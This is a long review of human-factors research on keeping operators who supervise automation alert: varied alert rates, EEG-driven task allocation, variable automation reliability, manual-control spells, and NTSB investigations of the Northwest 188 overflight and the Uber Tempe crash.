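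NASA funded *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters* (Freeman, 2000), which started from the problem that airline pilots mostly monitor automation that rarely fails. Freeman's system measured people's alertness by electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. To keep people moderately alert, it showed events faster when alertness fell and slower when it rose. Freeman recognized from the start that a faster pace might make people more alert but worse at the task.

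*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) describes the design theorist Donald Norman's suggestion of a car that steers precisely but feels loose and wobbly, so that the driver would pay more attention. Norman drew on the street designs of Hans Monderman, who removed markings and priority rules so that people had to look out for each other. The reasoning is similar to that for varying tempo, in that the driver has to take more care than the system strictly needs, although a car that always felt wobbly would not count as tempo variation.

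Other researchers have changed the surroundings rather than the system. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, describe an industrial music program whose tempo rose when workers were most tired, and which reportedly improved their vigilance. In another experiment, people watched best with discontinuous and unpredictable background sound, such as rock music. Later researchers suspected that familiarity with the music mattered more than variety. Al-Shargie and colleagues found contradictory results for many of the remedies they reviewed.

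### Chimes that came and went in a cycle

The MIT trial is the most direct test of a varied alert rate in a long, quiet shift. Each of the nine students did two four-hour sessions on different days, one with alerts and one without, in random order. They earned $400 for the two sessions, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. They wore wireless headphones so they could hear the alerts anywhere in the room.

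Each alert was two pairs of the doorbell-like chimes and lasted about three seconds. Because their number followed a preset cycle, the chimes carried no information about the vehicles or targets and meant only that the student should look at the screen.

The alerts did not help the group. Students' scores for finding targets and destroying hostile ones tended to be lower with alerts, though the difference was not statistically significant. In both sessions, they spent nearly the same proportions of their time watching the simulation, multitasking and ignoring it, and about as long using the controls. Some said the alerts confused them because they had already been using the interface for a while and could not see why they were being alerted.

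Mkrtchyan and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the students being too attentive to need the alerts. The students were distracted for only 12% of the time, or about 29 minutes of a four-hour session, so even perfect alerts could have recovered no more than that. This reasonably explains why the alerts did not help, but not why scores tended to fall. If that tendency was real, the alerts made attentive operators perform worse.

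The trial also had only nine students, so it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was large, roughly as big as the typical variation between students in how much their scores changed. It therefore cannot rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

#### The student who seemed to gain

The main evidence for the alerts comes from the most distracted student. In his session with alerts, he watched the simulation 40% of the time, multitasked for 29% and ignored it for 31%. He was the only one of the nine students who reliably paid more attention when alerts came more often. He scored above the group's average with alerts and below it without them.

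But his own score was lower with alerts than without. He moved up relative to the group only because the average score fell further than his did. He also had the alerts on his first day, and students generally paid less attention on their second, so his standing in the group may have dropped without the alerts because he was tired of a familiar task.

The positive result could also be luck. If the alerts had affected nobody, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least one of the nine students would show a reliable positive link between alerts and attention. The student who showed it had the most attention to recover, which is somewhat encouraging. Still, Mkrtchyan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the alerts can be useful for distracted operators. That conclusion needs support from the new experiment they plan, with people who find it hard to keep paying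 attention.

The trial compared a session in which the spacing of alerts varied on a cycle to a session without alerts. It had no third session with evenly spaced alerts, so even a clear benefit would not have answered the main question about tempo, which is whether the variation helped or just the chimes.

### Questions about the traffic

Unlike a chime, which only prompts people to look, a question gives them something to look for. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tested questions with eight people who supervised a simulated air traffic control system at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). Four were students and four were staff, none of them professional controllers, though all had taken part in similar studies.

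The automation directed about 12 aircraft at a time. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen, and the participant had 30 seconds to answer it. A counter showed the number of right and wrong answers. One set of questions dealt mostly with the present, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy one. A harder set also asked for predictions, such as whether two aircraft would come dangerously close in a given number of minutes.

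Each participant worked with both sets. With each set, the automation failed once after 7 minutes of supervision and once after 29 minutes. Each time, an alarm sounded, the questions stopped, and the participant had to direct the aircraft by hand.

Participants rated their workload every two minutes. Their ratings jumped when the automation failed, but the jump was smaller after the harder questions, particularly when the failure came late. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the harder questions had prepared people to take over. The jump may also have been smaller partly because the harder questions were more work and had already raised workload before the failure.

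The harder questions made no reliable difference to how far apart people kept the aircraft, how much of the time collision warnings were active or how many instructions they gave. No two aircraft came closer than the 5-nautical-mile minimum in any condition, so the task may have been too easy to show an improvement in safety.

Every participant answered questions of some kind, so the trial cannot show whether asking questions is better than asking none. It also did not test whether questions help people notice failures, because an alarm announced every failure. The questions came at a fixed interval, so the trial tested steady prompting rather than varied tempo.

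Answering the prompts could take up to 30 of every 100 seconds, and participants complained that they were annoying. Those who had experienced an early failure were especially annoyed, but they also found the questions more useful. Kim and colleagues think the tool is probably too distracting for a working control room and suggest using it to train controllers instead.

### Altering a voice when attention drifts

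The best evidence for the second premise comes from people watching lectures. In *Mindless Attractor*, Arakawa and Yakura (2021) wanted a way to recover attention that did not depend on people's willingness to obey an alert. Speakers often change their tone to hold an audience, so the researchers had a computer vary the lecturer's voice in a similar way. It halved or doubled the volume, or raised or lowered the pitch by one tone, and switched the change on and off every three seconds.

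In the first experiment, ten people watched a 30-minute lecture at home with their phones beside them. For half of the lecture, an experimenter watched each person by webcam and pressed a button whenever they seemed to stop paying attention. The computer then randomly altered the voice or left it unchanged, and the experimenter was not told which. People returned to the lecture after 17.7 seconds on average when the voice changed and after 32.3 seconds when it did not.

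Lapses were randomly assigned to receive the change, so the comparison is much stronger than one between attentive and inattentive people. The statistical test treated lapses from the same person as independent, which overstates its certainty, but the difference is large. Three people said they had noticed no change, and they also regained attention sooner (15.9 seconds against 28.3).

The experiment also gave no sign that a louder voice is better at regaining attention. A quieter voice, though harder to hear, immediately preceded the return of attention in 19 of the 50 cases where the computer used it, compared with 7 of 47 for a louder voice. The four kinds of change did not differ reliably, but contrast with what came before may matter more than loudness.

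A second experiment tested something closer to a usable product, with software that used head angle to judge whether each of 20 people was looking at the screen. Each person had ten minutes with the altered voice, ten with a short beep every three seconds while they seemed distracted, and ten with neither. The voice and the beep reduced the total time spent distracted by similar amounts. Both shortened lapses but did not reduce how often they occurred. People were much more willing to use the system with the altered voice.

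Saving a supervisor about 15 seconds matters only if a fault could disappear or do harm in that time, and the slow targets in the MIT simulator could not. The lecture watchers had no rare signal to detect, and Arakawa and Yakura did not test whether the watchers learned more. Most control rooms also lack a continuous voice to alter, although a designer could try altering a background hum that follows the state of the plant.

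In *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration*, Bodala, Li and colleagues (2016) had people watch a simulated factory for an intruder, and made the task harder from time to time by obscuring the scene with artificial rain. They report improved vigilance, based on brain activity and eye movements. Obscuring the view in a real system would also hide intruders, so its designers would need to show that people catch enough extra intruders when the view is clear to make up for those they miss when it is obscured.

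### Letting the operator's state set the pace

Alerts on a timetable inevitably reach some people who are already paying attention. A system could avoid this by responding to the operator. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) lists three possible triggers for changing the automation: events in the task, a drop in the operator's performance, and measurements of the brain or body.

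The argument for brain measurements is partly practical. They run continuously without interrupting anyone. Supervisors do so little that there is hardly any performance to measure instead, and help triggered by a fall in performance comes only after the harm has begun.

#### Event rates driven by brain activity

Freeman tested such a system with 70 students in seven groups of ten. For 40 minutes they watched for pairs of lines that were slightly taller than usual. The display normally showed 20 pairs a minute. In the main group, it sped up to 60 when the EEG suggested low alertness and slowed to 6 when the EEG suggested high alertness. In a second group, these changes were reversed.

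Each person in these two groups had a partner in a control group who saw the same changes of pace at the same times, regardless of the partner's own brain activity. If it matters that changes come when a person needs them, the partners should have done worse.

They mostly did not. In the main group and among its partners, sensitivity (d′) dipped early and then recovered slightly, and by the end it was much higher in both than in the other groups whose pace changed. Freeman suggests that the changes themselves may have kept people suitably alert, regardless of whose brain triggered them, but says this needs replication.

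This is the most encouraging result for tempo variation so far, but changing the pace was clearly not enough alone. Detection fell below 50% in the group with the reverse arrangement and in its partners, although their pace varied too. The two arrangements probably produced different patterns of change. Fast events raised the alertness measure, which tended to end a fast spell in the main group but prolong it in the reverse group, where a high measure had triggered it. The main group may have done better because its pace changed more often, or because it spent less time at 60 events a minute.

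A group with a constant 20 events a minute would have helped to separate these explanations. Freeman ran constant groups only at 6 and 60 events a minute, and people detected more signals at the slower rate, as in older experiments. During fast spells, people whose pace varied scored higher on a measure of alertness than people who had the fast pace throughout. This supports the second premise for alertness, but more alert people do not necessarily detect more signals.

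A related thesis, Hadley's (2001) *Psychophysiological Measures and Performance Effects in an Adaptive Sustained Attention Task*, found more benefit from the timing. It used the same three rates, with one target a minute. It compared people whose EEG drove the changes of pace with partners who saw the same changes and with people whose pace changed at random. Accuracy declined less over time in the EEG-driven group. Freeman sat on the thesis committee, and the two projects may share participants, so they should not count as independent tests that disagree.

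#### Warnings after a lapse

Other systems sound a warning when attention fails, without changing the pace. *Developing an EEG-based on-line closed-loop lapse detection and mitigation system* reports that in earlier experiments, sounds could reduce lapses and help people maintain their driving performance. But drivers sometimes did not respond, and in those cases their brain activity hardly changed. The warnings in those experiments came only after the driver had failed to correct a drift out of the lane, which could be too late on a real road.

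Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, propose a system that would raise alerts on weaker evidence, and so more often, when an operator's brain activity suggested poor hazard recognition. They recorded EEG from 70 construction workers who judged photographs of building sites, and tried to sort the workers into high, medium and low performers. The study did not test live alerts. It also looked for differences between people, whereas a system for long shifts has to detect changes in the same person's attention.

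Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reviewed 34 studies and concluded that current monitoring does not reliably distinguish controllers who have too little to do from those who have too much. This is a serious weakness for a system that varies tempo, because speeding up the work might rouse a bored controller but could overwhelm a busy one whose measurements look similar.

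Good timing may not be the most important factor. In a driving simulator experiment that Cabrall and colleagues describe, Natasha Merat and colleagues returned control to drivers either on a fixed schedule or once they had looked away from the road for a certain time. Drivers controlled the car better on the fixed schedule, because they could prepare to take over, while the other arrangement always returned control to people who were not looking at the road.

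### Changing the system, the display or the job

Alerts and changes of pace are among several ways of dealing with inattentive supervisors. Cabrall and colleagues sorted the options into six groups. Three raters then read 34 publications on keeping people engaged in supervisory control and decided which options each publication favored. A rater's first choice counted as one point and a second choice as half a point.

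| Approach | Example | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid the supervisory role | Skip partly automated cars | 3.0 |
| Reduce the amount of supervision | Return control to the driver at intervals | 33.5 |
| Change how the role seems to the person | Make a car feel less controllable than it is | 5.5 |
| Train, select or reward operators | Award points for good driving | 23.5 |
| Support the operator's understanding | Show clearly what the automation is doing | 34.0 |
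| Use cues from the task and surroundings | Show how fast the car is closing on another | 32.0 |

The points reflect what researchers recommend and don't measure whether it works. They are also rough, since all three raters agreed on a first choice for only 6 of the 34 publications. The figure for avoiding the role is low partly because the search looked for ways to keep people engaged in supervisory control, and so was unlikely to find authors who wanted to abolish the role.

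Some researchers and companies favor abolishing the supervising role. Victoria Banks and her colleagues watched people use a Tesla's automated steering and speed control on the road and saw signs of complacency. They argued that a person should either drive or have no part in controlling the car. Ford and Waymo had both chosen to skip the stage at which a driver must constantly supervise. Removing the role solves the problem of inattentive supervisors only where the automation can manage alone, and many plants and vehicles still need someone to step in.

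A better display interrupts nobody, but, as Bainbridge argued, the operator may not look at it. An operator who is looking elsewhere can still notice a change in the system's own behavior through sound or movement, though such a change may disturb the work or damage trust.

Trust is the main difficulty with Norman's wobbly car. Cabrall and colleagues say the design may be unethical because it deceives the driver, and they doubt that manufacturers would want their products to seem worse than they are. They suggest directing the driver's sense of uncertainty towards the road or other people. A more honest option is to have the car's behavior convey true information. In one simulation they cite, an automated car varied how tightly it kept to the center of the lane to show how capable it was, and drivers adjusted their trust accordingly. Such changes give the operator a reason to attend to them,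 unlike the MIT chimes.

### What alerts and prompts cost

#### Repetition

None of the trials provides much evidence about the third premise. The longest exposure in the MIT, Delft, lecture and event-rate experiments was a single four-hour session, whereas an operator would hear the alerts for months. Mkrtchyan and colleagues did not compare the effects of early and late alerts. One lecture watcher reported having stopped caring about the beep within ten minutes.

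Arakawa and Yakura hope that their altered voice will stay effective for longer, because it does not depend on people's conscious cooperation. They acknowledge that people might get used to it and suggest imitating different voices to keep the changes new. That could delay habituation, but variety will not help if people learn that none of the changes means anything.

Another response is to make an alert stronger when people ignore it. Cabrall and colleagues timed the warnings in a Tesla from around 2017, which began with a message telling the driver to hold the steering wheel. The edge of the display started to pulse after 2 seconds, and beeps followed after 15. At 30 seconds the beeps became continuous and the car began to slow down, and at 37 seconds its hazard lights came on. These warnings are hard to ignore, but a driver can satisfy the system by touching the wheel while thinking about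 something else.

#### Alerts to people who are already attending

Even a correct alert can be annoying. One participant in the lecture study was disgusted to hear the beep while looking up an unfamiliar word on a phone. Wrong alerts are worse, and several people said that the beep broke their concentration. One found it more disruptive than having no help.

The software in that study classified people's attention correctly about 80% of the time, but when it classified someone as distracted, the experimenter agreed only 47.6% of the time. It detected 58% of people's distracted time but also reacted during 15% of their attentive time. Because people were attentive for most of the lecture, that 15% added up to more time than the distraction it correctly detected.

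The share of the software's alerts that are justified would depend on how often its users are distracted. If it worked equally well in a control room, about 75% of its alerts would be justified for operators who were distracted 44% of the time, as in Hart's experiment, but only 34% for operators distracted 12% of the time, like the nine MIT students. This is a reason to reserve alerts for people or periods with a lot of distraction. If alerts improve attention, a smaller share of them will be justified, because there will be fewer lapses to detect.

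False alarms can also cause a "cry wolf" effect, which Zhou and Liao describe as people responding late to a warning, or not at all, after too many false ones. Chimes meant only to draw attention don't signal a fault, so they can't be false alarms, but an operator who repeatedly looks up and finds nothing may still learn to ignore them. Designers could make the chime sound unlike any real alarm, so that this habit is less likely to carry over to real alarms.

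Arakawa and Yakura offer the most promising answer to false alerts, which is to make them less bothersome. The same error-prone software triggered both their altered voice and the beep, yet the voice drew few complaints and worked about as well. In their first experiment, people also rated their workload no higher with the altered voice than without it. A faint change may be enough for someone glancing at a phone, but someone who is half asleep may need an unmistakable one.

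#### Interruptions at the wrong moment

A prompt can also distract people from a real event. Cabrall and colleagues cite an experiment in which control switched between the person and the automation every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with shorter cycles, but they had to work harder and favored one part of the task. The experimenters warned that very short cycles could disrupt multitasking.

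Kim and colleagues avoided one such conflict by stopping their questions as soon as the automation failed. This works only if the system detects its own failure, and operators are there partly to catch the failures it misses. A system could also hold back its prompts while someone is using the controls. That would have spared the MIT students some confusion, but it would not help an operator who is sitting still and watching carefully, because the system has little to distinguish that operator from one who is daydreaming.

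## Trials that vary reliability or return work to the operator

An operator who has watched a machine get everything right for an hour has little reason to keep checking it, and a chime does not provide one. Designers can try to provide one in two other ways. They can vary the automation's reliability so that the operator never settles on a fixed opinion of it, or they can return an automated task to the operator for a while. Both change how often the operator must act, so both vary the system's tempo.

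The case for varying reliability draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a mindset that forms when a person first meets a device and strengthens each time the device behaves the same way. Routine, repetition and very high or low workload encourage it. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reasoned that automation with constant but imperfect reliability would lead people into this mindset, while automation with varying reliability would keep them open-minded. They predicted that people using the two kinds of automation would be equally good at catching its failures at first, but that their performance would then diverge.

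### Constant and variable reliability

The best-known test of this prediction is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), which reports two experiments with 40 people. The first seems to be an experiment with 24 adults that the 1992 report describes in detail.

Each person did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The automation did most of the third job, watching four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, the pointer on one gauge shifted away from the middle. If the automation detected this fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice and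 press the right key before the fault corrected itself.

| Schedule | Malfunctions the automation caught per ten minutes | Malfunctions left to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate periods | 2 and 7 in alternate periods |

The experiment had four half-hour sessions. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also to supervise the automation because it was not completely reliable. For the last 20 minutes, they switched the automation off without warning, so participants had to deal with all 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period themselves.

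In the first ten minutes the groups did not differ reliably. In every later ten-minute period, people with variable reliability caught more of the failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth period, while the rate for people with constant reliability stayed low. The difference began at about 20 minutes, according to the 1993 paper. When the automation stopped working, the constant group improved but never caught up. The variable group reacted just as fast as the constant group and did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks.

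This is the strongest result so far in favor of a varied tempo. The varied schedule was compared with constant ones, which the MIT chimes were not, and its average of 4.5 failures per ten minutes fell between their averages. If frequent failures kept people alert, the constant low-reliability group should have done best, but according to the 1992 report, the two constant groups did not differ from each other.

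That last finding is shaky. Each constant group had only six members if the researchers divided the 24 people evenly, and people with highly reliable automation had just two failures to catch in each period. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, a later study by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, found that the level of reliability did matter. Participants did similar tasks and caught 91% of the failures when the automation missed 35% of malfunctions, but only 80% when it missed 10%. Even so, a simple effect of failure frequency cannot easily explain why people with an intermediate number of failures did best.

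#### Why the result may not carry over to a quiet shift

In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments, people who monitored only the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Steady reliability therefore seems to have affected how people divided their attention among competing tasks. An operator watching one system in a silent control room is closer to the people who had only the gauges, while one who also has a report to write or a phone to read may be closer to those with three tasks. But even the people with only the gauges were busier than most supervisors.

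The ten-second limit also matters. If one look is enough to spot a fault, someone who checks the gauges every 12.5 seconds will catch 80% of faults that last ten seconds, while someone who checks every 30 seconds will catch a third. A modest difference in how often people look can therefore produce a large difference in detection, and that difference could disappear in a plant where faults persist.

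The simulation also gave people no sign that they had missed a failure. Someone who missed both failures in a high-reliability period saw a machine that appeared perfect, which would strengthen the sort of mindset Langer described.

### Making automation fail on purpose

Few designers would want to apply this result directly, because the extra failures can themselves cause harm. If a system catches 99.9% of malfunctions and the operator never checks it, one malfunction in 1,000 gets through. If the designer lowers the reliability to 95% for half of the time, the automation misses about 25 in 1,000, and an operator who catches 80% of those lets five through. The operator would need to catch more than 96% of the misses to match the original system with nobody watching.

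In the experiment, the person and the computer together did better with variable reliability. That was possible because the automation was poor to begin with, missing at least an eighth of malfunctions even at its best. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues gives a better reason to care about complacency in very reliable systems: an operator who has stopped checking will be slow to notice a total breakdown. A designer might accept some extra small failures to prevent one disaster. But operators might ignore or disable a less reliable machine, and Bainbridge's warning about trust applies here.

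The variation must also be large enough to notice. People in the experiment could easily tell two failures from seven, but nobody on an ordinary shift could tell whether a system fails once in 10,000 operations or once in 20,000.

A safer arrangement would add simulated failures without changing the system's real reliability, and the system would quietly handle any the operator missed. Airport screening does something similar with test images. This keeps the protection that the automation provides, but the system must be able to distinguish simulated failures from real ones, and each simulation deceives the operator for a few seconds.

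#### Detecting a single failure

Operators of real systems may wait months for one failure. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman asked people to monitor a highly reliable automated system for a single failure, and again found that people monitored it poorly. This makes it less likely that the earlier results were due to the unusually unreliable automation in the 1993 simulation.

Experiments like this need many participants to give precise results, because each person either catches the failure or misses it and so supplies only one data point. If 10 of 20 participants catch the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Comparing several schedules would take hundreds of people. This is one reason researchers build simulations in which the automation fails far more often than any airline would accept.

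### Ten minutes of manual control

Adaptive automation usually takes work away from overloaded operators. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues that it should also do less when workload is low, because too little work can be as disastrous as too much. The aim is to keep the operator's workload within a suitable range.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested briefly returning an automated task to the operator. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand over three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. In the comparison groups, the gauges stayed automated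 throughout.

Everyone was poor at catching the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes with it. The two groups given ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more failures afterward than before.

The second group's improvement is harder to interpret because people chosen for a bad score tend to do better next time whatever happens in between, since bad scores are partly bad luck. Everyone in the first group took over the gauges regardless of score, so its result is good evidence that a spell of manual work can improve later monitoring.

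It doesn't show why. Handling the gauges might have reminded people what a malfunction looks like, or shown them how many malfunctions there were. It might also have helped just because it was a change of activity, in which case ten minutes of another task would have worked as well. Adding a group that did a different task mid-session would have helped distinguish these explanations.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The three half-hour sessions totalled 90 minutes and the manual spell ended at about minute 50, so the researchers could follow people for only about 40 minutes of automated work afterwards. The effect of a single spell might last a whole shift or fade within an hour.

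Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) did not replicate the effect in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*. They compared the original simulation software with a newer version, on two kinds of screen. Four groups took over the gauges manually halfway through the experiment, and a fifth never did. The manual period did not significantly change how many failures people caught, but the choice of software did. Mustapha Mouloua worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the result. However, with 60 volunteers split among five groups, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The remedy remains promising but unconfirmed.

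### Letting brain activity decide who does a task

A fixed manual spell comes whether or not the operator's attention has slipped. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center tried to time the handovers better by measuring engagement with EEG. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, compared four candidate measures and judged this one the best:

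engagement index = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Each term is the electrical power in one band of brain-wave frequencies. In the NASA-funded studies that followed, theta covered 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha 8 to 13 and beta 13 to 22. Beta tends to rise with alertness, while higher alpha and theta tend to go with low arousal or poor attention. If someone's beta power is 12, alpha 10 and theta 14, in any units, the index is 0.5. If drowsiness changes these values to 8, 16 and 24, the index falls to 0.2.

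#### The logic of the feedback test

Pope and colleagues tested the engagement index by connecting it to a task that could switch between manual and automatic control and watching how the whole loop behaved. They tested it this way because no one can measure a person's true engagement directly.

Under *negative feedback*, the person takes over the task when the engagement index falls, and the computer takes it back when the index rises. If manual work raises engagement and the index measures it, the index should rise soon after the person takes over and fall again once the computer does. The task should therefore switch between them frequently.

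*Positive feedback* reverses the rule. The person gets the task when the index rises, which should raise it further, and the computer gets the task when the index falls, which should make the person even less engaged. Control should therefore stay with either the person or the computer for long spells. An index unrelated to engagement would produce about the same amount of switching under both rules, so comparing the amount of switching tests whether the index tracks engagement.

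Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the test because Pope's team had studied only six people. Thirty-six students tracked a target with a joystick in manual mode and watched the computer track it in automatic mode. The system recalculated the index every two seconds and switched modes depending on whether it was rising or falling. The beta ÷ (alpha + theta) index again led to more switching under negative feedback in all three 16-minute trials. Two simpler indices showed no consistent pattern.

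This shows that the index differs between tracking and watching. The difference may come from engagement, or from the hand movement that tracking requires. In later experiments on event rates, Freeman chose a task with very little movement, partly because nobody knew how movement affected the system.

#### Whether the timing improves performance

The students also tracked more accurately under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 compared with 12.03, about 8% lower. Technical problems limited this comparison to 18 people. The improvement did not depend reliably on which of the three indices was used, even though only one had produced the expected switching, so it may have had some other cause. Positive feedback is also a weak comparison because it is designed to let engagement become unstable. Better results than under positive feedback do not prove that a brain-driven system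 is better than an ordinary timetable.

Bailey and colleagues made the fairer comparison, in which students managed fuel and watched for failures in automated gauges while a tracking task switched on and off. For half of the students, the index of their own brain activity controlled the switching. Each of the others received a copy of one of these students' switching schedules. Among the 36 people analyzed, the two groups did not differ reliably in tracking, fuel management, detection of failures or workload. Students whose own brain activity controlled the switching caught 87% of gauge failures and those with copied schedules caught 77%, but individuals varied so much that chance could easily account for the difference.

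The timing may have helped the students whom a questionnaire had rated as more prone to complacency about automation. In this group, those with a copied schedule were worse at recalling instrument readings after each trial. This was one positive result among several comparisons and needs repeating. Every student's task switched back and forth, so the results also cannot show whether switching is better than leaving the task with either the student or the automation.

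In another experiment, Freeman used the index to make signals larger or smaller, but detection still fell from 61% in the first ten minutes to 43% in the last ten, with no reliable difference between the two feedback rules. People who heard a tone after each missed signal detected more of the large and medium signals than people who heard the same number of tones at times unrelated to their misses. Telling operators what they have missed may therefore help more than finding the right moment to change the task, but a system can tell them only about failures that it planted or later discovered.

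### Fictitious aircraft and other invented work

An air traffic control system could give controllers extra work without handing back any real task. When traffic is thin, it might add fictitious aircraft to the radar screen for the controller to direct along with the real ones. This would raise the tempo without making the automation less reliable. It would also exercise the controller's skills on a task close to the actual job.

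The trials of manual control and brain-driven switching support the idea only indirectly, because participants did work that was a real part of the task. Kim and colleagues' questions about simulated traffic were closer to invented work, but the harder questions did not reliably improve how well people kept the aircraft separated.

Fictitious aircraft also carry risks. Controllers who can tell them from real ones may treat them as a game and give them less care, or give them too much and neglect the real traffic. If the two look the same, a controller could send a real aircraft on a needless detour to avoid a fictitious one. The system would also have to remove the fictitious aircraft when a real problem arose, which is when a sudden change in the traffic picture would be most disruptive. A useful trial would compare fictitious traffic with an unchanged quiet screen and with the same number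 of additional real aircraft, and count only errors with the real traffic.

### What handovers cost

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, doubts that cycling a task between person and machine can work in the long run, because each switch of control burdens the person, but thinks it might work well if the switches could be made completely smooth.

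In a separate experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, 18 people did the three flight jobs by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for the next ten, and then took it back. They went through this sequence four times. Their performance after taking the job back was not significantly worse than before it was automated, which is somewhat reassuring. But each job was automated for only six people, and ten-minute averages would hide a brief drop in performance in the first few seconds, when a handover is most dangerous.

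The same experiment shows how returning a task adds to workload. People monitored the gauges better while the computer did the tracking, although this advantage faded with practice. A period of manual control may therefore worsen monitoring while it lasts but improve it afterwards, and a system that hands over a task as trouble begins would risk worsening monitoring when it is most needed.

Letting operators choose when to use automation can still increase their workload and errors. In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, half of the students could press a key to automate the tracking for ten seconds, while the others had it automated on schedules copied from the first group. Those who could choose rated their workload at 73 out of 100, compared with 61 for the others, and their fuel errors were about 43% larger. Deciding when to use the automation had become an additional task. Students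 who pressed the key more often also tracked worse, but they may have pressed it because they were struggling.

Frequent switching can also leave people unsure who is in charge. In the brain-driven version of this experiment, the computer kept the tracking task for only about ten seconds at a time. That is tolerable when the task is to center a dot, because the screen shows everything the person needs. Someone taking over a chemical process must first find out what it has been doing, which takes much longer, as Bainbridge's plant operators knew. If a pilot doesn't realize that the autopilot has just handed back control of the altitude, the altitude may go uncontrolled. Requiring the pilot to confirm each handover would reduce this risk but add another task. A fixed schedule is easier to prepare for, as Merat's drivers showed.

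Hancock's alternative is for the person always to keep part of the task, which requires no handovers. Twelve pilots in a simulator steered by hand and watched for faults in lights and gauges while dealing with targets on the ground. In one version the computer found each target, identified it and fired. In another it did everything except fire. Pilots reacted to the faults faster when they kept the final decision, even though this left them with more to do. But only the fully automated version required them to count how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, and counting could have slowed them down. Each version also lasted only six minutes.

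The handovers matter more when a remedy needs many of them. Suppose ten minutes of manual control improves monitoring for 40 minutes and then has to be repeated. An eight-hour shift would include nine or ten periods of manual control, totalling about an hour and a half, and nearly 20 handovers. If the system runs for one shift a day and fails once a month, operators would go through about 570 handovers for each real failure.

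Suppose also that the manual spells raise the chance of catching that failure from 40% to 80%, and that a botched handover does as much harm as a missed failure. The spells would then be worthwhile only if fewer than one handover in about 1,400 went wrong, before counting the efficiency lost during manual work. With one manual spell per shift, as Bainbridge suggested, the limit would rise to one handover in 150, if the benefit lasted all day.

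## Workplace evidence: accidents, airport screening and railways

The trials of alerts and handovers lasted a few hours at most, but people do supervisory jobs for years. Workplace records cover that longer period, but they are harder to interpret because few workplaces assign people to different conditions at random, and most records show what a person did but not what they were attending to.

### Two investigated lapses

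On October 21, 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet. Its pilots had been out of radio contact for over an hour. On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's human supervisor had been looking down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both events.

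| Event | Recorded at the time | Inferred, reconstructed or told to investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight 188 | Radio silence, the times of eight messages from the airline's dispatchers, a change of autopilot mode | The pilots' conversation and laptops, an unfinished change of radio frequency, the alerts on their screens |
| Tempe | The supervisor's gaze, her phone's video streaming, the car's speed and sensor data | What an attentive supervisor could have done, automation complacency |

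The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on flight 188 describes two pilots absorbed in a conversation about a new scheduling system, with their laptops open. That account comes from the pilots. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, which began on the final approach to Minneapolis. Both pilots said they had not fallen asleep, but the radio silence would have been the same if they had. The captain thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes, but he was probably a poor judge of the timing, since AVweb's *Northwest Pilots* reports that he was "blown away" when he realized how much time had passed.

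The lapse ended when a flight attendant called the cockpit to ask about the arrival time. By then the pilots had missed all eight dispatch messages and at least nine alerts about the flight's progress. The call resembles the telephone message that revived Mackworth's watchers, but it may have worked because it made a sound, not because it involved human contact, since every missed alert was silent. A dispatch message flashed green for 30 seconds and then stayed lit. Delta, which was merging with Northwest, later planned to add a sound to some of these messages.

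The evidence from Tempe is much better. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on video of the supervisor. She looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. The last glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction near the time of the crash. No comparable log exists to check the Northwest pilots' account.

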